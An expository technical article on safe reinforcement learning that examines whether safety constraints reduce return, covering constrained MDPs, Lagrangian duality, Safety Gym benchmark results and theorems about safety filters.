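# Do Safety Constraints Necessarily Reduce Return in Reinforcement Learning?

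## Returns, constraints and the comparisons people make

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds conditions on that behaviour, such as requiring that a robot not hit a person or that a car not run its battery flat. Researchers disagree about whether such conditions reduce reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) concluded from a suite of simulated robot tasks that costs and rewards "trade off against each other meaningfully". In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a theorem to argue that the trade-off is not inherent.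 Both conclusions can be right because the two papers compared different things.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, the situations the agent can face, and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions.

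The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. Chance in both the policy and the environment affects the return, so people rank policies by expected return, J(π).

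The value V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is to take a once than to follow the policy throughout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, a single deterministic policy achieves the highest value in every state.

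*CSPO* (2026) restates a 2002 lemma of Kakade and Langford that relates differences in return to advantages: for any two policies, J(π′) − J(π) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage, relative to π, of the actions that π′ takes in the states that π′ visits. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so a constraint that makes an agent take actions with an average advantage of −0.01 reduces return by 1. The lemma also implies that forbidding an action in a state does not reduce return if an equally good action remains available there or if the agent never reaches that state.

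### Kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) treats every safety constraint as a rule that defines a feasible subset of policies, within which the learner looks for the best one. The same description fits limits that few people would call safety constraints, and five kinds are common.

The most common constraint is a budget on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost function alongside the reward, and a policy is admissible if its expected total cost stays at or below a threshold. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station, where energy use is the cost and battery capacity is the limit. Because the budget applies to the average, individual trips can still exceed the limit. If consumption varies from trip to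 trip, a car whose average use just equals its battery capacity will run out of charge before reaching the station fairly often.

A hard state constraint does not allow such averaging. Oh and colleagues mark certain states as failures and require the probability of ever entering one to be zero. In one of their tasks, a simulated car drives to a goal among pillars inside a square wall, and touching a pillar or crossing the wall is a failure. The policy must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable, such as being just short of a pillar at full speed. Wachi and colleagues describe a softer version, the chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Problems with chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so some researchers cap the expected number of unsafe visits instead. That number is never smaller than the probability, so the substitute may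 forbid policies that the chance constraint would allow.

Bounded actions are the clearest case. The simulated car's wheels accept torques only between −1 and 1, which excludes every policy that would apply a torque outside that range.

An agent with limited observations gets only partial information about the state. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is directly ahead. It could see a door from many places, each requiring a different action, and an agent with no other information must treat those places alike.

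A restricted policy class limits which policies are available, even when the sensors have recorded all the necessary information. For example, designers often give a policy only the last few camera frames, so its actions cannot depend on something that appeared only in much earlier frames.

A safety filter enforces limits on actions and states by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing any unsafe action with a safe one. Engineers can run it during training, after training, or both.

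### Why a constraint cannot raise the best return

Let Π be the set of all policies for a task, and let F be a non-empty subset containing the policies that satisfy some constraint. The unconstrained optimum, U, is the smallest upper bound on expected return for policies in Π, and the constrained optimum, C, is the smallest upper bound for policies in F. Every policy in F is also in Π, so U is an upper bound for F too. Since C is the smallest such bound, C is at most U.

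C equals U exactly when, for every ε > 0, F contains a policy that returns at least U − ε. An optimal policy in F is enough, but the condition can also hold when F contains no optimal policy. If it holds, C is at least U − ε for every ε > 0, and therefore equals U, since C cannot exceed U. If it fails for some ε, every policy in F returns less than U − ε, so C is less than U.

The difference U − C is the optimum gap. A constraint can forbid many policies and still leave the gap at zero. If the fastest route home uses 40 kilowatt-hours, a 50 kilowatt-hour battery rules out every wasteful detour but still allows that route. The constraint is then slack, and its Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of energy that the next section explains, is zero. With a 35 kilowatt-hour battery, the fastest route is no longer possible and the budget becomes binding. The clause about policies arbitrarily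 close to the optimum covers a less obvious case. If the reward equals the throttle setting and the throttle must stay strictly below its maximum, the constraint excludes the one optimal policy, but the gap is still zero because the allowed settings can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The proof is uncontroversial because it assumes nothing about learning, safety or robots, but it does assume one task and one agent. If the designer changes the reward along with the constraint, or if other agents respond to the constraint, U and C belong to different problems and the inequality does not apply.

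### Four comparisons

The optimum gap is the difference between the best possible return without the constraint and the best possible return with it. It depends on the task and the constraint, not on the algorithm. The gap is hard to measure. Dynamic programming can compute both optima in small problems, but the simulated car has at least 40 observation dimensions, and nobody knows its best possible return.

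Experimenters nearly always compare two trained policies, one constrained and one not. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), for instance, scores each method by the safety it gains per unit of reward lost, relative to an unconstrained learner trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. This score has no sensible interpretation when the constrained policy gets more reward than the unconstrained one. Another kind of comparison measures a single trained policy with and without a safety filter. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the return lost in that case by √2·γ·ε·√δ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute size and δ caps how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε√δ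 is about 14,000, so the bound is useful only when the filter changes almost nothing. It also excludes anything a policy might gain by training with the filter in place.

Theorems about filtering tend to compare a filtered learner with the best safe policy. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines that benchmark as the maximum expected return "that a safe policy can accrue", and Oh and colleagues prove that learning under a perfect filter can get arbitrarily close to it. Because the benchmark already obeys the constraint, a learner can match it exactly even when the gap between the safe and unconstrained optima is large. The experiments in the same paper compare trained policies instead. The plain soft actor-critic baseline was unfiltered, but its episodes were cut off at the first violation, which gave it a good reason to stay safe.

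The last comparison is between the measured reward and the intended one. Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's story of a user who rewards an agent for making paper clips but forgets to add any limits, so an optimal agent turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. A constraint against doing so lowers the measured return but leaves the user much better off. This does not contradict the subset inequality, because the inequality concerns the measured reward, whereas the user judges policies by the intended one.

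### Splitting an observed difference

The comparison of optima and the comparison of trained policies are linked by a line of arithmetic. Define the learning shortfall as the optimum a learner aims at minus the return its trained policy achieves. Each achieved return is then an optimum minus a shortfall, and subtracting one from the other gives:

achieved difference (constrained − unconstrained) = −(optimum gap) + (unconstrained shortfall − constrained shortfall)

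Suppose the best possible return is 100 without the constraint and 97 with it, and the trained policies achieve 90 and 93. The unconstrained learner falls short of its optimum by 10 and the constrained learner by 4, so the constraint changes the achieved return by −3 + (10 − 4) = +3, even though it lowers the optimum by 3. In general, a constraint raises the achieved return when it reduces the shortfall by more than it lowers the optimum.

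Measured return can also fall when the constraint does not lower the optimum. Suppose the best possible return is 100 with or without the constraint, and the trained policies achieve 90 without it and 85 with it. An experimenter will report that safety reduced return by five points, but the gap arose because the constrained learner was worse at finding a high-return policy.

### Return and violations together

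The constrained optimum is the highest expected return among policies that satisfy the constraint. A policy that violates the constraint can achieve a higher return, which makes its shortfall from that optimum negative. In the example above, a supposedly constrained policy with a true expected return of 98 must be violating the constraint. A constrained learner's return therefore means little without its violation rate.

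In the 2019 benchmark, Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode and tested five algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) were trained without the limit. The two "Lagrangian" versions of these add an adaptive penalty on cost, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to satisfy the limit at every update. The figures below are averages over six tasks, with return and violation (the cost above the limit) given as fractions of PPO's.

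| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.211 | 1.030 |
| CPO | 1.021 | 0.573 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.025 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.380 | 0.056 |

CPO matched the return of unconstrained PPO, but only while exceeding its cost limit, with more than half of PPO's excess cost. Its return is therefore not evidence that an agent can satisfy safety constraints without losing return. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that fails its constraints below every agent that satisfies them. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a newer benchmark, where methods that beat its own on reward typically did so with a substantial loss of safety.

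TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were trained on the same tasks with the same limit, so they share the same constrained optimum. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 with almost no violation, so that optimum is at least about 0.565, and PPO-Lagrangian fell short of it by at least about 0.185. Some of the return that the safety constraint appears to remove in the bottom row was therefore lost because PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn. We can't tell from the table how much of the rest is optimum gap.

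### Three views

Views on the subject fall roughly into three camps. Some writers hold that constraints reduce return because they forbid some high-return behaviour, and stricter constraints forbid more of it. Wachi and colleagues, for example, say that requiring safety with certainty usually lowers reward. Others hold that learning safely can leave return intact, provided the enforcement blocks only behaviour that is actually unsafe. A third group holds that constraints can help a learner by keeping it away from experience from which it learns little. Oh and colleagues provide evidence for this view. One of their filters led to faster learning and a higher final return on a task where a car circles inside a wall.

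Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states which comparison it is making. Four questions remain in dispute. The first is whether limits on actions, states, information or policy structure exclude the best policy in the tasks people care about, which determines the optimum gap. The second is how much further return is lost through the method of enforcement. The third is whether the measured reward is the one the designers intended. The fourth is whether the experiments could detect a small loss. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per task and Oh and colleagues five, and a claim of "no loss" requires a test of equivalence, not just a failure to find a difference.

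## The view that safety has a price

The simplest argument that safety reduces return is that the highest-scoring behaviour is often risky. A robot that ignores hazards can drive straight to its goal, and a simulated runner rewarded for speed scores highest above any sensible speed limit. This argument can be stated as a theorem for CMDPs. The best possible return falls when the cost budget is below the lowest expected cost of any policy that reaches the unconstrained optimum, and each further cut of the same size reduces it by at least as much as the one before.

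### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow route, with a return of 7 and a cost of 1. The budget d caps its expected cost. If the robot takes the fast route with probability q, its expected return is 7 + 3q and its expected cost is 1 + 3q, so its expected return is always 6 more than its expected cost.

With a budget d between 1 and 4, the robot does best by using all of it. It sets q = (d − 1)/3 and earns a return of 6 + d, so cutting the budget by one unit lowers the return by one unit. A budget above 4 has no effect, because the robot can take the fast route every time and earn 10. No policy satisfies a budget below 1.

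At d = 2.5 the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip and earns 8.5 on average. A robot that must always take the same route has to take the slow one, and earns 7. Half of its loss of 3 comes from the budget and half from the ban on randomising. The coin toss meets the budget even though half the trips still have a cost of 4, because a CMDP limits only the average cost.

### The best return as a function of the budget

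Mixing is easy here because the robot chooses only once. In a longer task, return is not a linear function of the action probabilities, since changing them in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gets round this with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The variables are occupancy measures. For a discounted task, the occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

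ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is then Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)/(1 − γ), summed over all states and actions, and the expected cost has the same form with c in place of r. The programme is to choose non-negative values of ρ that maximise the return, subject to two conditions:

- for every state s′, Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the last sum runs over all s and a
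- Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≤ d

The first condition requires the time spent in a state to equal the time the agent starts there plus the time it arrives from elsewhere. Any ρ that meets this condition corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total of ρ over all actions in s. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, proved a similar result for undiscounted costs. Under some technical conditions, if the linear programme has an optimal solution, its value equals the best value in the original problem and some randomised policy achieves it. With a single budget, mixing two deterministic policies is enough, as in the example.

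C(d) is the constrained optimum at budget d. It never decreases as d grows, because a larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one allows. C is also concave, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The average of the best occupancy measures for two budgets obeys the accounting rule, its cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its return is the average of the two returns. The best policy for the average budget must therefore achieve at least that return.

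Because C is concave, it cannot flatten and then rise again, so it has no flat stretch below the lowest cost of any unconstrained-optimal policy. That cost is therefore a single threshold, with some loss everywhere below it and none above it.

It also means that tightening a strict limit lowers the return more per unit than tightening a loose one. If the example also had a middle route with a return of 9.5 and a cost of 2.5, cutting the budget from 4 to 2.5 would lower the return by only 0.5, but cutting it from 2.5 to 1 would lower it by another 2.5. So even if a moderate limit barely lowers the return, a severe one may still lower it a lot.

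### The multiplier as a price

The slope of C at a given budget is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls λ the "shadow price", an economists' term for the value of one more unit of the constrained resource. For the electric car in the previous section, λ is the extra return from one more kilowatt-hour of battery. In the two-route example, λ is 1 for budgets between 1 and 4 and 0 above 4.

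The same number appears when a designer replaces the constraint with a penalty, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a common way of solving CMDPs. The learner maximises the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

where J_c(π) is the policy's expected cost. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a fixed λ ≥ 0. This value is never below C(d), because a policy within the budget pays no penalty and may even collect a bonus. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes g(λ) as small as possible, and the duality gap is the difference between that smallest value and C(d).

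At d = 2.5, the fast route scores 10 − 1.5λ and the slow route scores 7 + 1.5λ. The higher of the two scores is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 8.5. The even mixture also has a return of 8.5, so the duality gap is zero. If the robot may not randomise, g stays the same but the best return within the budget drops to 7, which leaves a gap of 1.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero whenever three assumptions hold. Rewards and costs must be bounded, some policy must satisfy every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the agent must be free to use any policy that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The result is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap. The proof uses the averaging argument above: occupancy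 measures form a convex set, so C is concave, which together with Slater's condition implies a zero gap. Slater's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. At d = 1 the robot has no room to spare, yet the gap is still zero, because g(λ) = 7 for every λ of 1 or more and the slow route also earns 7.

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities differ from the target policy's by a total of at most ε in each state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The loss therefore approaches zero as the network's approximation improves, though with γ = 0.99 the bound on the difference in occupancy measures is 100ε.

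The theorem strengthens the view that safety reduces return, because it shows that penalties and budgets give the same trade-off. A designer cannot recover the lost return by replacing a budget with a well-chosen penalty. Ray and colleagues still prefer constraints, partly because a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

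The theorem allows the loss of return to be small. Because C is concave, it lies below its tangent lines, so the optimum gap is at most λ times the smallest amount by which an unconstrained-optimal policy exceeds the budget. If that amount is 30 units and λ is 0.01, the constraint reduces return by at most 0.3.

### Ties at the right price

When the duality gap is zero, solving the dual problem gives the value of the constrained optimum but not necessarily a policy that achieves it. At λ = 1, the penalised reward is 10 − 4 = 6 for the fast route and 7 − 1 = 6 for the slow route, so it is also 6 for every mixture of the two. Maximising the penalised reward therefore doesn't favour the even mixture over the fast route, which exceeds the budget, or the slow route, which leaves part of it unused.

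*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) argues that such ties are widespread. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often needs a randomised policy, in which case the deterministic and randomised policies must tie at the optimal multiplier. In the paper's example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise stay at the base as much as possible. The agent can solve this problem by choosing between the two available moves with equal probability in every state. But the penalised agent spends half its time at the base if both multipliers are below 1, and if one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that region for good. All policies tie when both multipliers equal 1.

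Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training, while the agent operates. In the two-route example, the robot would take the route with the better penalised score, then raise λ if the trip's cost was above 2.5 and lower it if the cost was below 2.5. Once λ reaches 1, the robot alternates between the routes, and its average return approaches 8.5 while its average cost approaches 2.5. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this kind of switching satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one. The average return comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B bounds how far any single reward can be from its required average.

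Most experimenters instead stop training and evaluate one final policy. If it always takes the slow route, they record a return of 7 and a loss of 3, although the budget accounts for only 1.5 of that loss.

### Chance constraints and uncertain models

The result above depends on return and cost both being averages over the same occupancy measure. A chance constraint does not fit that form. The common substitute, a cap on the expected number of unsafe visits, can be stricter than necessary. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) show in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the substitute lowers the best return by at most λδT/(T + 1), where δ is the permitted probability of failure and the episode runs from step 0 to step T. The substitute's multiplier, λ, is measured in units of return per unit of the share of time spent in safe states. With λ = 20 and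 δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 1. The same expression bounds the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem.

Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy, so the substitute formula may greatly reduce return in tasks where safety is already difficult. Some of the loss that seems to come from safety would then be due to using a convenient formula.

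Model uncertainty causes a different problem. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie within some range, and judges both return and constraint by their worst cases. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-state example that the duality gap can then be positive. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, but must collect at least a set amount of a second reward that only the second state provides. One action keeps it in the first state. The other keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to the second state, from which it always returns on the next step. The return is worst when p is low, because the agent leaves the first state often, while the second reward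 is worst when p is high. Since the two worst cases involve different values of p, no single occupancy measure gives both worst-case values, and the averaging argument fails.

Ma and colleagues let p range from 0.25 to 0.75, set γ to 0.5, and report a gap of 21/22 when the required second reward is 1. That figure cannot be right, because no policy in their example can guarantee a second reward of more than 2/9. Their formulas do give a gap for requirements the agent can meet, so the theorem still holds, but the gap in this example is small. With a requirement of 1/9, the best return is 1.700 and the dual value is about 1.727. The gap also depends on which policies are allowed. An agent that tosses a coin once at the start and then always takes the same action would earn 1.727 and close the gap.

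In this example, the safety requirement lowers the agent's return by 0.3 despite the duality gap, because without the requirement the agent would stay in the first state and earn 2. The gap means only that no single Lagrange multiplier reproduces the constrained optimum.

### Safety Gym

For years the best-known experimental evidence that safety reduces return came from Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues. They designed its tasks so that reward and safety would conflict, and they included unconstrained algorithms to confirm that an agent could perform well without behaving safely. The full benchmark has 18 constrained tasks, in which one of three robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with either a few hazards around or many. The robots are Point, a simple robot that turns and moves; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs.

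The table gives the final return of each constrained algorithm as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, averaged over three training runs per task.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.784 |
| Few hazards | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 |
| Many hazards | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 |
| Doggo | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.552 |

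Over the full set, the two Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit, with less than 3% of PPO's excess cost. CPO again exceeded it, with 59.3%.

The losses are large even without the Doggo tasks. On the Point and Car tasks together, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 47% of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian earned 36%. The losses are also large when each method is compared with its own unconstrained version. Over all 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 30% of TRPO's.

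The rows for few and many hazards fit the view that safety has a price. The cost limit stayed at 25 per episode while the number of hazards rose, so the limit ruled out more of the high-return behaviour. But crowded tasks are also harder to learn, and these numbers cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm by hand and warned against treating the results as the best it could do. The section on enforcement methods covers newer algorithms.

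### How the loss varies by task

An average over 18 tasks doesn't show how much the loss can differ between them. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) provide useful comparisons in *UNIQ*, a paper on learning from recordings of behaviour that an agent should avoid. To produce the recordings, they trained one unconstrained and one constrained policy for each of six tasks. Four of the tasks come from Safety Gym. In the other two, a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant earn reward for running but have to respect a speed limit.

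| Task | Return, unconstrained | Return, constrained | Change | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, constrained | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 26.8 | 25.3 | −6% | 57.8 | 22.3 | 25 |
| Car-Goal | 35.2 | 25.7 | −27% | 61.9 | 21.0 | 25 |
| Point-Button | 30.0 | 15.6 | −48% | 129.9 | 24.4 | 25 |
| Car-Button | 25.5 | 4.1 | −84% | 245.5 | 51.6 | 50 |
| Cheetah | 3,027 | 2,751 | −9% | 626.7 | 14.1 | 25 |
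| Ant | 2,972 | 2,830 | −5% | 624.0 | 18.7 | 25 |

The loss in return ranges from 5% to 84%, so a single figure would be uninformative. Part of the variation comes from how much cost the constrained policy had to remove. On Car-Button, the policy lost about three times as large a share of return as on Car-Goal, but it also removed nearly five times as much cost. Per unit of cost removed, the loss was larger on Car-Goal, at 0.66% of the unconstrained return compared with 0.43% on Car-Button.

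The constrained ant incurred 97% less cost than the unconstrained ant and earned 5% less return. Even that 5% is uncertain, because the spread that Hoang and colleagues report around the unconstrained ant's mean return is 1,020, about seven times the difference between the two policies. Returns also varied much less under the constraint, with a spread of 12 instead of 401 for the cheetah and 146 instead of 1,020 for the ant.

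Hoang and colleagues trained the unconstrained policy in each pair with PPO and the constrained one with SIM, which they introduced in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023). SIM uses preset thresholds to sort the agent's past attempts into good and bad ones, then trains the policy to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad. They say they chose it because it earns much higher returns at lower cost than other safe methods. That makes it a reasonable stand-in for the best available constrained learner, but the policies in each pair still differ in algorithm as well as in constraints. The constrained Car-Button policy also slightly exceeded its limit.

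### Optimum gap or learning shortfall?

Critics of this view can accept the theorem and still object that the experiments don't separate how much the constraints lower the best achievable return from how far the trained agents fall short of the best return they could achieve. The objection is clearly right in several cases.

Doggo is one such case. Unconstrained PPO taught the robot to walk and reach its goals, while the two Lagrangian methods earned almost nothing. A robot that can walk should be able to earn something within a budget of 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000, even if it walks only when the way is clear. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to the algorithms' difficulty in learning to walk safely. The penalty can cause such failures directly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) warns that a large multiplier can make policy updates too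 big and destabilise learning.

Car-Button is another, as the averaging argument shows. Suppose the car chooses at random before each episode, following the unconstrained policy with probability 50/245.5 (about 20%) and staying parked otherwise. If a parked car earns nothing and incurs no cost, the expected cost is exactly 50 and the expected return is 5.2. The constrained policy earned 4.1 at a slightly higher cost, so this random mixture would have beaten it. Training therefore lost at least a fifth of the return the car could have earned within its cost limit.

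Conversely, a comparison can understate the return lost to a constraint if the unconstrained policy falls short of its optimum. The cheetah's unconstrained policy earned 3,027, but in a later experiment by Hoang and colleagues, an imitation method trained on recordings from the two cheetah policies reached 3,721, with a cost of 823. The unconstrained policy was therefore at least 694 below its optimum. The constrained policy's return of 2,751 is 9% below 3,027 but 26% below 3,721.

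The objection weakens the numbers more than it weakens the view. In the running tasks, reward rises with speed and the constraint is a speed limit, so obeying it almost inevitably lowers return. In the goal tasks, the hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through without slowing down. Going around them lengthens the trip, so the robot reaches fewer goals in a fixed number of steps. Some optimum gap is very likely wherever hazards often lie in the way, but Point-Goal shows that it can be small. A policy within the limit can earn at least 25.3 there, close to the 26.8 that PPO earned without a limit.

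Better learning algorithms alone would not be enough to measure the gap, because a trained policy's return is only a lower bound on the optimum, and the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true gap. In a problem too large for the linear programme, g(λ) would give an upper bound on the constrained optimum for any choice of λ, but computing it requires the best possible policy for the penalised reward, which deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find.

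## The view that safe learning can lose nothing

Some researchers accept that a constraint can lower the best achievable return but deny that learning under it must lose anything more. They rely mainly on a theorem about perfect safety filters that Oh and colleagues published in October 2025. The theorem counters the common worries that a safety filter interferes with learning and that a policy unaware of its filter will keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the agent "chatters" between the policy's choices and the filter's corrections.

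### States from which safety can last

The theorem concerns the hard state constraint from the first section, which requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero. Oh and colleagues call a task with this constraint a safety-critical Markov decision process. It is the limiting case of a CMDP in which the cost budget is zero.

The agent must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a test problem in which these states are easy to calculate. A cart moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1, and its position must stay between −1 and 1. At speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. A cart at 0.7 moving right at speed 1 is still within the limits, but it will reach 1.2 even with full braking.

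Oh and colleagues therefore work with controlled-invariant sets. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the agent inside it forever. Ω* is the largest such set that contains no failure states. For a cart at position p moving right, Ω* consists of the states within the limits where p + v²/2 is at most 1. From any state outside Ω*, every policy has some chance of failing eventually. Inside Ω*, an action counts as safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω*. A policy satisfies the hard constraint from every state in Ω* exactly when it takes only safe actions.

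### The perfect filter

Let φ(s, a) be the action that a safety filter returns when the policy proposes a in state s. A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state s in Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

When the cart is at rest in the middle of the line, the filter lets every proposal through. At position 0.5 and speed 1, only full braking is safe, so the filter turns every proposal into −1. (This is an extreme case of action aliasing, which can slow learning and which the section on enforcement methods covers.)

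The next step is to treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered process, the states are those in Ω* and the agent may propose any action. The reward and next state follow from the filter's output. To the learner, this is an ordinary MDP in which no proposed action can do harm.

### The three parts of the theorem

The first part is that learning is safe. If an episode starts in Ω*, the agent stays in Ω* forever, because the filter returns only safe actions. This holds for any learning algorithm at any stage of training, even when the network's weights are still random.

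Second, an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on every stationary discounted MDP with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process, because the filtered process is such an MDP. The usual conditions still apply, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration. Tabular Q-learning has such a guarantee. Adding the filter does not create a guarantee for an algorithm that lacks one.

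The third part is optimality. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the policy and the filter together come within ε of the best safe policy's return in the original problem. The reason takes two steps:

- Take any safe policy. The filter never changes its actions, so it earns the same return in the filtered process. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return.
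- Take any policy in the filtered process. After filtering, all its actions are safe, so the policy and the filter together form a safe policy with the same return. The best filtered return therefore cannot be higher than the best safe return.

Oh and colleagues' own proof goes through the Bellman equation, which says that the best value of a state is the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

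V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The Bellman optimality equation for the safety-critical process takes the maximum over safe actions, and the one for the filtered process takes it over the filter's outputs for all proposed actions. Those outputs are exactly the safe actions, so the two equations are the same. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so both processes have the same optimal values.

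### What the learner does not lose

The theorem compares the learner with the best safe policy, so it does not bound the optimum gap, which is 1 per step in the cart problem. The cart's reward at each step is minus its distance from the nearer of the positions 2 and −2. Without a constraint, it would park at 2 and earn 0 per step. The best safe policy parks at 1 and earns −1 per step, as does a learner that has converged under a perfect filter.

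We can compare the two kinds of loss in this problem using Zhang and colleagues' results. The optimal safe controller, which they derived analytically, scored −219.37. PPO trained through a filter built from the true safety boundary scored −219.40. PPO trained through a filter that ignored the cart's limited braking scored −187.46, but it broke the position limit in every episode. The constraint therefore lowers the optimum by at least 31.9, about a thousand times the 0.03 that PPO lost by learning under the accurate filter.

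The theorem therefore supports Oh and colleagues' claim about the trade-off for the learning process but not for the task itself, because a cart that must stay within 1 of the centre can never achieve as high a return as an unconstrained one.

### The assumptions

The theorem requires every training episode to start in Ω*, which must not be empty. The rewards must be bounded, and neither the rewards nor the dynamics may change over time. A perfect filter must exist and stay fixed, and the agent must use the same filter after training.

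The last condition matters because the policy never learns to avoid unsafe proposals. If it proposes to accelerate into a wall and the filter brakes instead, the learner sees only the result of braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the idea, warned that a filter placed after the learner has to remain active once training ends. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a loop under a ceiling, with a layer that corrected unsafe actions. Every test episode was safe with the layer in place, but none was safe when they removed it after training.

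The requirement that Ω* not be empty excludes some realistic models. If arbitrarily strong gusts of wind were possible, however unlikely, every action would carry some chance of a crash and Ω* would be empty. The designer would then have to accept a small probability of failure, and the theorem would not apply.

### Earlier results for finite problems

Oh and colleagues describe their proof as the first of its kind, but that claim needs some qualification. The 2017 shielding paper treated a filtered problem as a new MDP with the unsafe actions removed, though it worked from a finite model of the environment. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then proved that finding the best safe policy reduces to finding the best policy under their filter, for finite MDPs in which the designer knows the transition probabilities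 that matter for safety.

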